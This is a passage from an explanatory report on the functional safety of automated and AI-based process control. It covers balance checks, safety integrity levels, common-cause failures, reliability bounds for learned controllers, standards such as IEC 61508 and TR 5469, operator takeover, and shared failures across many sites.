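With an alarm limit of half a foot, software would have flagged the false level after about three minutes. The displayed level still had more than 40 feet to rise, so the operators would have had over four hours to stop the pumps. The lined reservoir leaked about five cubic feet a second, which would have lowered the water by about a fiftieth of an inch in 12 minutes, too little to distort the result.

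People did not reliably notice such patterns on their own. The Osage and St. Louis operators had graphs of the water level, but when the investigators asked, only one recalled ever seeing anything unusual on them. That operator remembered the level freezing once or twice until someone reset it.

A balance check has weaknesses too. The readings often jumped when both pumps ran, so a limit of half a foot might have set off many alarms in the autumn of 2005. The jumps were a symptom of the loose pipes, but staff could have come to ignore the alarms, as Enbridge's staff did with leak alarms. The calculation also depends on knowing the flow. If the pumps delivered 3% less water than the software assumed, a 40-foot fill would appear 1.2 feet short.

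Balance checks are best at catching sudden errors. If the sensors had risen by only an inch a day, each night's balance would have looked almost perfect while the total error reached four feet in seven weeks. Catching this drift would have required comparing the readings with something fixed, such as the gauge on the turbine pipe or a painted mark on the wall.

Engineers can apply the same idea to energy. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 0.65 kWh, so a kiln that supplies 650 kWh of heat an hour for evaporation should remove about 1,000 kg of water an hour. Suppose 10,000 kg of dry air passes through the vents each hour, and the humidity sensors show that each kilogram carries away 0.07 kg of water from the timber. That accounts for only 700 kg. The humidity reading might be too low, the airflow measurement might be wrong, or heat might be escaping through a damaged door. An agent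 with access to these figures could compare them every hour and ask someone to find the cause of any discrepancy.

### What an inspection has to cover

Inspectors need to check whether a safeguard would work where it is installed, as well as whether its parts function. AmerenUE tested the backup probes in 2004 by putting them in water, and they sent the right signal. Tests after the breach showed that the probes and relays still worked. But the probes were too high, and someone could have found this by comparing their height with the survey of the wall.

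Software changes need the same attention. In September 2005, a programming error at Taum Sauk disconnected one of the two pumps from the backup probes. The error did not contribute to the breach, because that pump had already stopped, but nobody discovered it until the investigation. A test that wetted the probes and checked that both pumps stopped would have revealed it. The company would have needed to repeat that test after every change, since the original test was out of date within weeks.

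An inspection should also continue for as long as the safe state has to last. BHP could have tested its brakes by parking a loaded train on level track, disconnecting the cable, leaving the brake handle where it was and waiting. The brakes would have held for the first 59 minutes, so a test that ended by then would have missed the fault.

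## Safety layers and how much reliability can be shown

A hidden fault does less harm if something without that fault can still stop the process. Hazardous plants therefore have several layers of protection, each meant to work when the earlier ones fail. When a machine takes over from an operator, the plant can lose a layer or end up with two layers that depend on the same sensor.

### Layers around a tank

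Suppose the tank in the earlier examples holds solvent, so an overfill could start a fire. The control loop is the first layer. If the loop fails and the level rises too far, an alarm sounds and an operator can stop the pump. If the operator misses the alarm, the safety instrumented system stops the flow into the tank. Engineers call this a trip. A low wall around the tank would contain the spill but not prevent it.

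Engineers rate a safeguard like the trip by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. Two international standards set out how low that probability has to be. IEC 61508 covers safety equipment for all industries and is mainly for manufacturers, while IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants. Both sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL applies to one function, such as stopping the pump at a high liquid level, not to the whole safety system, as Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

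| Level | Function needed less than once a year: chance of failure on demand | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

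Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

A company does not need to watch its trip fail to estimate these numbers. For a simple trip, the usual approximation is:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ · T / 2

Here λ is the rate of faults that would disable the trip without anyone noticing, and T is the time between tests. On average, such a fault lasts half the interval before a test finds it. If λ is one fault in 50 years and staff test the trip every year, the result is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. Testing every three months would reduce it to 1 in 400.

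Manufacturers and plants estimate λ from the records of many similar devices. The formula covers parts that break, but not design mistakes, such as the backup probes that sat too high at Taum Sauk. To limit design mistakes, the standards require particular methods of specification, programming, review and testing, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). So a SIL describes how carefully people built and checked a function, as well as how often to expect it to fail.

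### Independence against skill

If safety layers fail independently, their probabilities of failure multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that control of the solvent tank fails 0.1 times a year, the operator misses the alarm 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. The tank then overfills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

If the company removes the operator, overfills become ten times as frequent. To bring the rate back down to 0.0001 a year, it would need a trip that fails only 1 time in 1,000, which is one integrity level higher than the current trip.

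Now suppose 5% of the control failures come from a faulty level sensor that the trip also reads. The trip cannot work in those cases. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Overfills a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and independent trip | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Independent trip only | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Trip only, sharing a sensor with the controller | 0.1 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) | 0.006 |
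| Operator and trip, both relying on the shared sensor | 0.1 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01) | 0.005 |

The shared sensor makes overfills about six times as frequent, although it causes only one control failure in 20. Bringing back the operator hardly helps if the alarm also depends on that sensor, because the alarm won't sound when the sensor fails. An operator who looked into the tank would help much more.

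A better controller hardly helps either if it shares a sensor with the trip. If a new controller made 90% fewer mistakes of its own but kept the shared sensor, the tank would still overfill about 0.005 times a year. Keeping the old controller but giving the trip its own sensor would reduce this to 0.001. With a fully independent trip, a controller that failed five times as often as the old one would cause no more overfills than the new controller with the shared sensor.

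Learned controllers tend to read many measurements, and engineers may be tempted to include a plant's safety sensors because they are often among its best-maintained instruments. If the controller judges the level using the same sensor that triggers the safety trip, one bad reading can both cause an overfill and prevent the trip.

### What test running proves

The 0.1 control failures a year in the tank example would be hard to demonstrate for a new controller. If failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance:

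e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The closed-loop test on the distillation column at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours. If no control failures occurred in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/840 per hour, or about 31 failures a year.

| Running time without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | About 31 a year |
| 1 year | About 3 a year |
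| 30 years | 0.1 a year |
| 34 years | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 342 years | 1 in 1 million hours |

The true rate may be far below the bound. The 840 hours of running cannot rule out 31 failures a year for the Yokkaichi controller, though few people would expect that many. A rate of 1 failure in 100,000 hours is only the threshold of SIL 1 for a function that works continuously, and showing it would take 34 years without a failure. If the controller failed once during the test, the bound would be about 4.7/n, and the company would need 54 years to show the same rate.

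The same rule applies to equipment that works on demand, with n as the number of attempts. To show that a standby pump fails to start less than 1 time in 100, a company needs about 300 successful starts in a row. With one test a week, this takes almost six years.

Forty plants running the same version of the controller would accumulate 34 years of operation in about ten months. But all forty could run for that long without encountering the one condition the controller cannot handle.

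The bound is valid only if the failure rate is constant and the test conditions represent those the controller will meet later. The 840 winter hours at Yokkaichi cannot support a claim about August. Conditions matter even more than hours for software, which usually fails because of an unusual input rather than from wear. A thousand hours of steady operation may not include a single stuck valve. Somebody also has to notice every failure, and a process can easily go wrong while its readings look normal, as happened at the reservoir and the timber kiln.

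Simulators can provide more test hours and more faults, but the results then apply only to the simulated plant. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a technical report on AI in functional safety, recommends checking a simulator against physical tests before relying on it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report in full.

Retraining restarts the count because the new policy is a different controller. It may behave better in the cases that prompted the retraining and worse in one that the old policy handled well. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier tests for this reason. On a strict count, a controller that retrains every day, like the cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested, never accumulates more than 24 hours of operation, so the upper bound on its failure rate is three a day. Its full record across retrainings is better evidence,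 but only if there is some reason to think that each retraining changed little.

Replaying recorded faults after each update, as Vyas and colleagues recommend for language models, can show that a model has become worse at handling familiar faults. It does not make the old model's running hours count as evidence of the new model's reliability.

### A simpler controller for the limits

Companies cannot wait 34 years, so they commonly avoid relying on the learned controller for safety. They keep the safety instrumented system separate, and the controller cannot change it. If the controller issues a bad command, the trip should still work 99 times in 100, and the company can support that figure without knowing anything about the controller.

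Many designs add a backup controller between the learned controller and the trip. The backup, such as a PID loop with fixed limits, is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor watches the process and gives control to the backup when the plant gets too close to a limit. The backup may use more energy or make less product, but it should keep the process out of danger.

The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Suppose the trip acts at a level of 2.9 metres, and the backup needs two minutes to stop the solvent flowing in. The monitor can calculate the remaining margin:

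B = 2.9 − h − v · t

Here h is the level in metres, v is how fast it is rising, in metres per minute, and t is the two minutes the backup needs. The monitor switches when B reaches zero, which happens at 2.8 metres if the level is rising by 5 centimetres a minute and at 2.7 metres if it is rising by 10. A monitor with a single fixed limit would have to assume the fastest possible filling, so it would always switch at 2.7 metres or lower.

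Control theorists call a more general version of B a barrier function. It stays positive while the backup can still keep the plant safe. For a reactor, the function would have to account for heat that the reaction is about to release, which is much harder to calculate than the level in a tank. TR 5469 notes that such limits tend to be conservative. Very tight limits make the learned controller behave like the limiter, so the company gains little from installing the controller.

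A monitor can also look for signs that the learned controller is outside its competence, before the process approaches a limit. It might compare the readings with the training data or check the controller's confidence estimate. These signs are useful but unreliable. TR 5469 notes that a neural network can be confident and wrong. The margin B does not depend on the controller's confidence estimate.

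Having several learned controllers vote is less reliable than it looks. If two controllers each fail 1 time in 100, independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If 10% of each controller's failures affect both, they fail together about 1 time in 900. Two networks trained on the same data could easily share more than 10% of their failures. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, computers and sensors, which should help, but each difference adds cost.

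The safety argument also has to cover the monitor, the sensors it reads and the backup, because each can have faults of its own. Engineers need to test the switch as well as each controller. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) similarly recommends that companies set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and add the new ways of failing to their safety procedures. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries.

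### What the safety system leaves exposed

A trip protects only against the hazards engineers designed it for. At Yokkaichi, a high-pressure trip would not stop the column from making butadiene that was slightly too impure to sell, because the column would still be safe. A controller could also wear out a valve by moving it every minute without breaking any safety limit. The company needs separate limits for quality and wear, and someone has to check them.

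Needless shutdowns are another problem. A controller that saves money by running close to a limit will cross it more often, and each trip stops production. Restarting can also be hazardous, as it was on the Marshall pipeline. After several unnecessary trips, managers may want to raise the limit or add a delay, as AmerenUE did at Taum Sauk.

A bad controller also makes accidents more likely even if nobody changes the trip, because the trip has to work more often. If a new controller for the solvent tank failed twice a year instead of once every ten years, a trip that fails 1 time in 100 would allow about 0.02 overfills a year, 20 times as many as before. The trip would also move to the right-hand column of the SIL table, because the plant would need it more than once a year. A company that replaces a controller therefore has to redo the risk analysis, even if it leaves the safety system unchanged.

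Processes with no easy safe state are the hardest case. Stopping the solvent pump makes the tank safe, and someone can decide the next morning what to do. A reactor that needs constant cooling, a hall full of running servers or an aircraft cannot safely stop at once. The backup has to run such a process for hours or days, with a low failure rate throughout. Engineers also have to show that the backup can take over from any state the learned controller might leave the process in. In the simulated reactor with fouled cooling surfaces, a backup that could only open the cooling valve further would have been useless.

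### Standards for AI in safety functions

The dispute is about whether a learned component may be part of the safety function itself. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) also describes AI as previously forbidden in this field. The standard's wording seems less absolute. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard's software part rates AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A company could in theory have argued for using AI, but it would have had to persuade an assessor with very little guidance to rely on.

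TR 5469 offers some guidance but no binding requirements. It classifies uses of AI by how much the safety function depends on them. The examples in the last column apply this scheme to the solvent tank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A learned model decides when to trip the pump |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but makes no decisions | It checks the trip's sensor for faults |
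| B1 and B2 | Helps people develop the safety system | It suggests tests for the trip's program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Is separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | It forecasts next month's demand for solvent |

A learned controller like those at Yokkaichi and Fadhili would probably be at level C. The report allows only offline training at levels A to C, so a controller that kept learning while it ran a hazardous process would not fit the scheme.

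The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods where those standards fall short. For class III, no methods are yet known that would reduce the risk enough, so the scheme doesn't allow its use at levels A to C. The code libraries beneath a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. Whether a trained network can be used at those levels therefore depends largely on which of the two classes an assessor assigns it.

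A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. A joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing it, according to the British standards body BSI. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* from the Serbian standards body ISS.

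IEC 61508 is also changing. The software part of its third edition reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a progress page from DPS, Albania's standards body. A draft scope on BSI's site covers class I software, and class II only in combination with TS 22440. That would end the ban, if it was one, but companies could make little use of the change until TS 22440 was finished. BSI's draft of the software part also mentions class III, which is hard to reconcile with the view that no adequate methods exist for that class.

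### May a learned component perform a safety function?

Lundteigen gives four reasons for doubt. The specification of a learned component is only implicit in its training data, so there is no complete document to check the component against. Nobody can review a trained network line by line. Under the standard, safety functions should be simple enough to verify fully and should behave the same way each time. A high-level trip meets all of these conditions with one sensor and one comparison, and replacing it with a neural network would be hard to justify.

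Supporters can point to PLCs, which many safety engineers opposed using in safety systems in the 1980s because software was hard to inspect, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, provided a way to use them, and they are now standard. But engineers could write down what a PLC program should do and check the code against it. The objection to learned components is that engineers can't make this check, so better programming methods alone may not overcome it.

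The case for a learned component is stronger where nobody can write the specification. No engineer has a formula for what a person looks like on camera, so a safety function that stops a vehicle for pedestrians may need a trained model. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes a modified F-15 that NASA flew in the early 2000s with a neural network intended to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. The aircraft had a pilot aboard and flew over nearly empty desert, so these flights are not evidence that such a system is ready for wider use.

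Ladkin uses this type of controller to criticise TR 5469, which describes an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. In the aircraft, the learned part helped to produce the commands themselves and could keep changing in flight. Prediction is only the report's example, so that part of the criticism seems too strong. But the report also treats the algorithm as conventional software that existing standards can handle. This does not describe a learned policy that outputs valve positions, so the report's advice may suit industrial control less well than image recognition.

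There is more agreement about language models. CISA and its partners write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because they can invent plausible but false information. The statement is not legally binding, but an operating company that ignored it would find that difficult to explain.

At present, a learned component is most promising as an extra safeguard that can request a shutdown but cannot prevent one. Suppose a learned monitor at the solvent tank caught nine in ten of the faults in the shared sensor, perhaps by comparing the level with the flow. Overfills would fall from 0.006 to about 0.0015 a year. If the monitor failed completely, the tank would be no more likely to overfill than before, and if it raised a false alarm, the plant would lose some production. Staff would still have to look after the other safeguards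 as carefully as they would without the monitor.

A claim this modest can also be tested. To show that it misses fewer than 1 fault in 10, the monitor would need to catch about 30 faults without a miss, compared with about 3,000 to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The 30 faults would need to include slow drift, as in the Swedish kiln, because a monitor could catch every sudden jump and still miss the drift it was there to detect.

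## Returning control to people

A safety trip can stop a solvent pump by itself, but a person usually has to find out what went wrong and restart the plant. People also have to step in when neither a controller nor its backup can handle a situation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes this job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the rare and difficult ones.

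Automating the easy tasks also takes away the operator's practice. After years of watching a machine, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. When someone has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated plants, where people rarely intervene, may need to spend the most on training.

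She also feared that early automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running the process by hand, and that the next generation would lack their skills. Remote operations centres could face the same problem, since some of their staff once worked on the equipment they now supervise.

A takeover can fail because the operator does not notice that the machine needs help, does not understand the situation, or no longer has the skill to deal with it. These problems need different remedies.

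### Noticing that help is needed

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone still has to notice if the alarms stop working.

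Operators can also overlook a mistake by the software helping them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Fourteen diagnosed faults unaided. The other 42 had software that diagnosed each fault, and for some students it also recommended repairs or carried them out after approval.

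The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one. Of the 42 students who used it, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

Of the 18 students who made this mistake, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. But as a group, the 18 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens before approving an action is therefore weak evidence that they really checked it.

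### Understanding the situation

An operator who runs a process by hand knows what it has been doing and roughly what it will do next. This knowledge takes time to build, and Bainbridge reports that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to a sudden takeover request from a machine starts without this knowledge.

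The machine's decisions can be just as hard to follow. No operator could check the work of the cooling controller that compared about 100,000 options every five minutes. Bainbridge anticipated this problem, noting that a person can only judge whether such decisions look acceptable. She argued that if people have to check the details, the computer must decide at a pace and by a method they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

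Better displays may help, though perhaps not with the newest systems. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that people performed better when they could see what the automation of individual components was doing. They did not find the same benefit in a further experiment with automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. They advise caution in applying the principle to software that acts like an agent, so a screen explaining a language-model agent's plan should have its own tests.

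### Keeping the skill

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured how quickly people forget a procedure they rarely use. They taught 240 engineering students one of three versions of the start-up procedure for a simulated waste-water plant, and analysed the results of 226. After two hours of training, the students had to start up the plant without help. A week later, some practised for about 30 minutes. A week after that, everyone tried the start-up again.

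The table shows the average amount of purified gas they produced, in litres, for students who practised and students who had no refresher.

| Task | No refresher: after training | No refresher: two weeks later | Practice: after training | Practice: two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 337 | 83 | 329 | 207 |
| Later steps depend on conditions | 396 | 19 | 378 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 435 | 294 |

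These figures exaggerate the forgetting, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best run after training with their first run two weeks later. The students were also beginners, and operators with years of experience would probably forget more slowly. Comparing the groups is more informative. Which refresher the students received, if any, accounted for 13%, 18% and 35% of the otherwise unexplained variation in output in the three tasks. In the task that depended on conditions, however, the refreshers taken together did not raise output significantly.

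Other skills can last much longer. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors. For rare emergency procedures on children, *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* found that performance was 15% lower after six months and no better than that of untrained doctors after four years. A plant therefore has to test how well its own operators remember what they need to do, rather than copy its training interval from another job.

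Skill may also depend on which tasks the machine takes over. When Manzey and colleagues removed the aid after two hours, students who had done the repairs themselves controlled the system better than at the start. Those whose aid had done the repairs did slightly worse. The effect was weak, but it suggests that operators benefit from doing some of the work even if the software makes the diagnosis.

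### When automation helps the operator

The students did better with the aid as long as it was right. They diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group, and reported a lower workload. If 43% of people follow a wrong diagnosis and everyone else finds the right one, the aid improves the overall result when:

1 − 0.43p > 0.91, so p < 0.21

Here p is the share of faults that the aid gets wrong. By this estimate, people are better off with the aid as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single wrong diagnosis, and people would presumably trust an aid less if it often failed. It also counts every mistake equally, but an aid that got all the minor faults right could still do more harm than good if it was wrong about a fault that destroys the plant.

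In 18 experiments that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reviewed in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made performance worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They acknowledge that the experiments included few real operators in realistic settings.

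In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked for the effect in four studies from nuclear control-room simulators. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators dealt with failures. The researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators losing track of the process but, after experts reviewed the cases, concluded that the expected performance losses were absent. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how well people handled failures.

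*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) makes the argument in more detail, using an experiment with expert operators in a full-scale simulator. The operators were, if anything, more aware of the situation with more automation. Wickens and colleagues object that the automation never failed in this experiment. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software that guided the operators kept working. Also, the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values.

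The objection about the valve is a good one, but the result is still useful because well-tested software may well fail less often than the equipment it controls, and in those cases automation could make an operator's job easier. The evidence on takeovers after the automation itself has failed still comes mainly from laboratory experiments. These used diagnostic aids and automated procedures rather than learned controllers or language-model agents, which may fail in ways that are harder to recognise.

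### How long a takeover can take

Whether a person can take over in time depends on how long the process can go wrong before it causes harm:

time left = time to harm − (detection + orientation + decision + action)

Detection is the time from the start of the fault until someone notices it, and orientation is the time they then need to work out what is happening. The table uses invented figures to compare two processes. In the solvent tank, the level is 60 centimetres below the rim and rising by one centimetre a minute. In a small gas vessel, the pressure will become dangerous in 90 seconds.

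| | Solvent tank | Gas vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 60 min | 90 s |
| Detection | 5 min | 10 s |
| Orientation | 15 min | 60 s |
| Decision | 5 min | 15 s |
| Action | 1 min | 10 s |
| **Time left** | **34 min** | **5 s too late** |
| With 2 s of delay on a remote link | 34 min | 7 s too late |
| If someone must then drive for 90 min | 56 min too late | Over 90 min too late |

The two-second link delay makes no practical difference to the tank. Delay matters more when a person steers a process with many small corrections, because they have to wait to see the effect of each one.

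Travel time can make a slow process as unmanageable as a fast one. If a valve at the tank needs closing by hand, a crew 90 minutes away will arrive too late, even if it leaves as soon as the alarm sounds. A crew 20 minutes away that left at the alarm would arrive just as the operator finished deciding what to do, so travel would add no delay. But the operator would have to send the crew before knowing whether the alarm was real.

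It is easy to underestimate how long detection and orientation take. The operators of the pipeline that ruptured at Marshall took 17 hours to recognise a leak that, under their emergency plan, they should have found in minutes. Even with the aid, Manzey's students took an average of 21 to 29 seconds to identify one of nine faults they had just studied. An operator who was supervising another site when the alarm sounded could easily need more than the 60 seconds allowed for the gas vessel.

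Bainbridge argues that if a fault can cause harm within seconds, the response has to be automatic, however expensive that is. If no reliable automatic response is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the process. Assigning a takeover to someone who cannot complete it in time does not improve safety, though investigators may later blame that person.

### How many machines one person can supervise

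A simple estimate, called fan-out, compares how long a machine can work alone with how long each intervention takes:

fan-out = time a machine can be left alone / time per intervention + 1

If a vehicle can drive itself for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person could in theory supervise 58/2 + 1 = 30 vehicles. That person would have no spare time, and the vehicles would have to need help one at a time, in strict rotation.

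Calls for remote assistance are less orderly. Suppose one person supports 20 vehicles, each of which needs two minutes of help once an hour. This adds up to 40 minutes of work an hour, so the person is busy two thirds of the time. If calls arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short calls and a few long ones), the mean wait is:

ρ / (μ − λ) = (2/3) / (1/2 − 1/3) = 4 minutes

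Here λ is the number of calls per minute, μ is the number of calls one person can handle per minute, and ρ is the share of time the person is busy. Waits become much longer as the number of vehicles approaches the fan-out limit.

| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 min |
| 20 | 67% | 4 min |
| 25 | 83% | 10 min |
| 28 | 93% | 28 min |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

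The formula overstates the longest waits, because a vehicle that is already waiting does not call again. But an average does not show the bad cases. With 20 vehicles, about one call in eight goes unanswered for more than ten minutes. This wait uses up part of the time budget before the assistant has seen the problem.

If a sudden storm or a closed road makes ten vehicles call at once and each needs two minutes, the last waits 18 minutes. Two people sharing 40 vehicles would reduce the mean wait for random calls from 4 minutes to 1.6, because one can often answer while the other is busy. But if 20 of the 40 vehicles called together, the last would still wait 18 minutes. A company should therefore staff for the largest group of vehicles likely to need help together, as well as for the average number of calls.

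The time per intervention must also include the time the assistant needs to understand the situation. If that takes two minutes, followed by two minutes of help, fan-out falls from 30 to 15, and one person could no longer keep up with 20 vehicles. Supervision may also be demanding between interventions. Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies of partly automated driving, with 1,482 participants, and found no significant difference in mental workload from manual driving. Drivers supervise only one vehicle, so this may not apply to an operator with 20, but a company should measure the workload before adding more vehicles.

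### Stopping safely without help

The most dependable remedy is to give people as much time as they need. If a machine can stop by itself and stay safe, an 18-minute wait reduces output but does not cause an accident. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Engineers can test a stop repeatedly and estimate how often it will fail, which is much harder to do for an operator's response to a fault nobody has seen.

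Stopping a machine while it waits for a person loses production and sometimes requires extra equipment to keep the machine safe. False alarms add to these losses and create pressure to loosen the limits that trigger a stop. Restarting also needs its own precautions, since some haul trucks moved when their connection returned. Stopping is of limited use for processes with no easy safe state, such as a reactor that needs constant cooling.

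### Drills and manual running

Simulator drills have the best experimental support of the remedies that rely on people. In Frank and Kluge's experiments, practising the task was generally the most effective refresher, and answering written questions about it was less reliable. In the task that depended on conditions, students who had only answered questions produced less than one litre of gas on average, while those who had done one test run produced 160 litres.

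*What should I do now?* reports on a small study of 24 trainee chemical technicians, who made fewer errors and responded faster in emergencies after short refreshers in virtual reality. It also notes that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

Simple drills can work. *Impact of a 3-Month Recall Using High-Fidelity Simulation or Screen-Based Simulation*, a randomised medical trial, found that a refresher after three months helped trainee doctors remember at six months how to resuscitate newborns, whether they used a realistic simulation or a computer screen. Bainbridge similarly thought that a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Drilling 20 operators for half an hour a month would take 120 working hours a year, and the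 simulator and instructor would add to the cost.

No simulator can include a fault that its designers have not thought of. Bainbridge therefore argues that training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving strategies, not set responses to particular faults. Trainers can also simulate faults that the operators do not know about, so that the operators have to work out what is wrong.

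Running the real plant by hand for a short time each shift avoids the differences between a simulator and the plant. If a controller saves 10% of a plant's energy and operators take over for one hour in every 12, the average saving falls to about 9.2%. The company also accepts a somewhat higher risk of mistakes during that hour. Manual running keeps operators familiar with the equipment, but it mostly gives them practice in normal conditions. The experiments on practice took place in simulators, so they support this remedy only indirectly.

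Some operators would welcome getting control back. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual.

### Handing back control in stages

A controller that runs into trouble can hand back control in stages. For example, it might stop choosing setpoints but leave the PID loops running, so that the operator decides on a tank's level without having to adjust the pump. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends that systems fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, down to the point where people can control the smallest details.

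The company has to maintain and test every intermediate mode, train operators to use each one, and make each change obvious. Bainbridge warns that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling, and that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than decline gradually. A controller that stopped correcting one valve without alerting operators, while still managing the rest, could be more dangerous than one that switched off completely.

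There is little direct evidence for staged withdrawal. The framework proposes it but does not test it. Results from Manzey and colleagues offer some indirect support, since students who kept doing part of the work were better at resuming all of it.

### Keeping people nearby

A local crew is the most expensive of these remedies at a small site. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for holidays and sickness. A crew that covers several sites costs less per site, but it can be at only one of them when a storm hits them all.

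The case for local crews comes from accidents and the time budget rather than from experiments. A nearby crew can close a stuck valve, check a water level or open the door of a smoke-filled room. The unheeded warnings at Taum Sauk showed that the crew also needs permission to act on what it finds. A crew that can stop the pumps without first persuading a distant control room is much more useful than one that can only report what it sees.

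## Failures shared by many sites

A faulty model, update or cloud service can affect every site that uses it, whereas a tired engineer in a remote operations centre affects only the sites assigned to that engineer. When a shared fault stops every site at once, local crews are seriously limited because each can be at only one site at a time.

Suppose a company has 40 sites, and the controller at each one fails on one day in 1,000. Restarting a site takes a crew four hours, and the company has five crews.

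| | Separate controllers that fail independently | One shared controller |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at each site | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Days with at least one site down | 39 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sites down on a typical bad day | 1 | 40 |
| Time to restart them all | 4 hours | 32 hours |

Each site is equally reliable whether it shares a controller or has its own, so the average failure rate doesn't show the difference. The company even has fewer days with a failure under a shared controller, because the sites fail together. But when one works stops, a water company can supply the town from a neighbouring works only if that one is still running.

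### Losing the cloud

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted services in its Northern Virginia data centres. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to automated programs that interfered with each other.

Software finds a cloud service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a network address. Many other AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. One program regularly made a new list of DynamoDB's addresses, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, put the lists into use. Each copy checked only once, before it started applying a list, that the list was newer than the current one.

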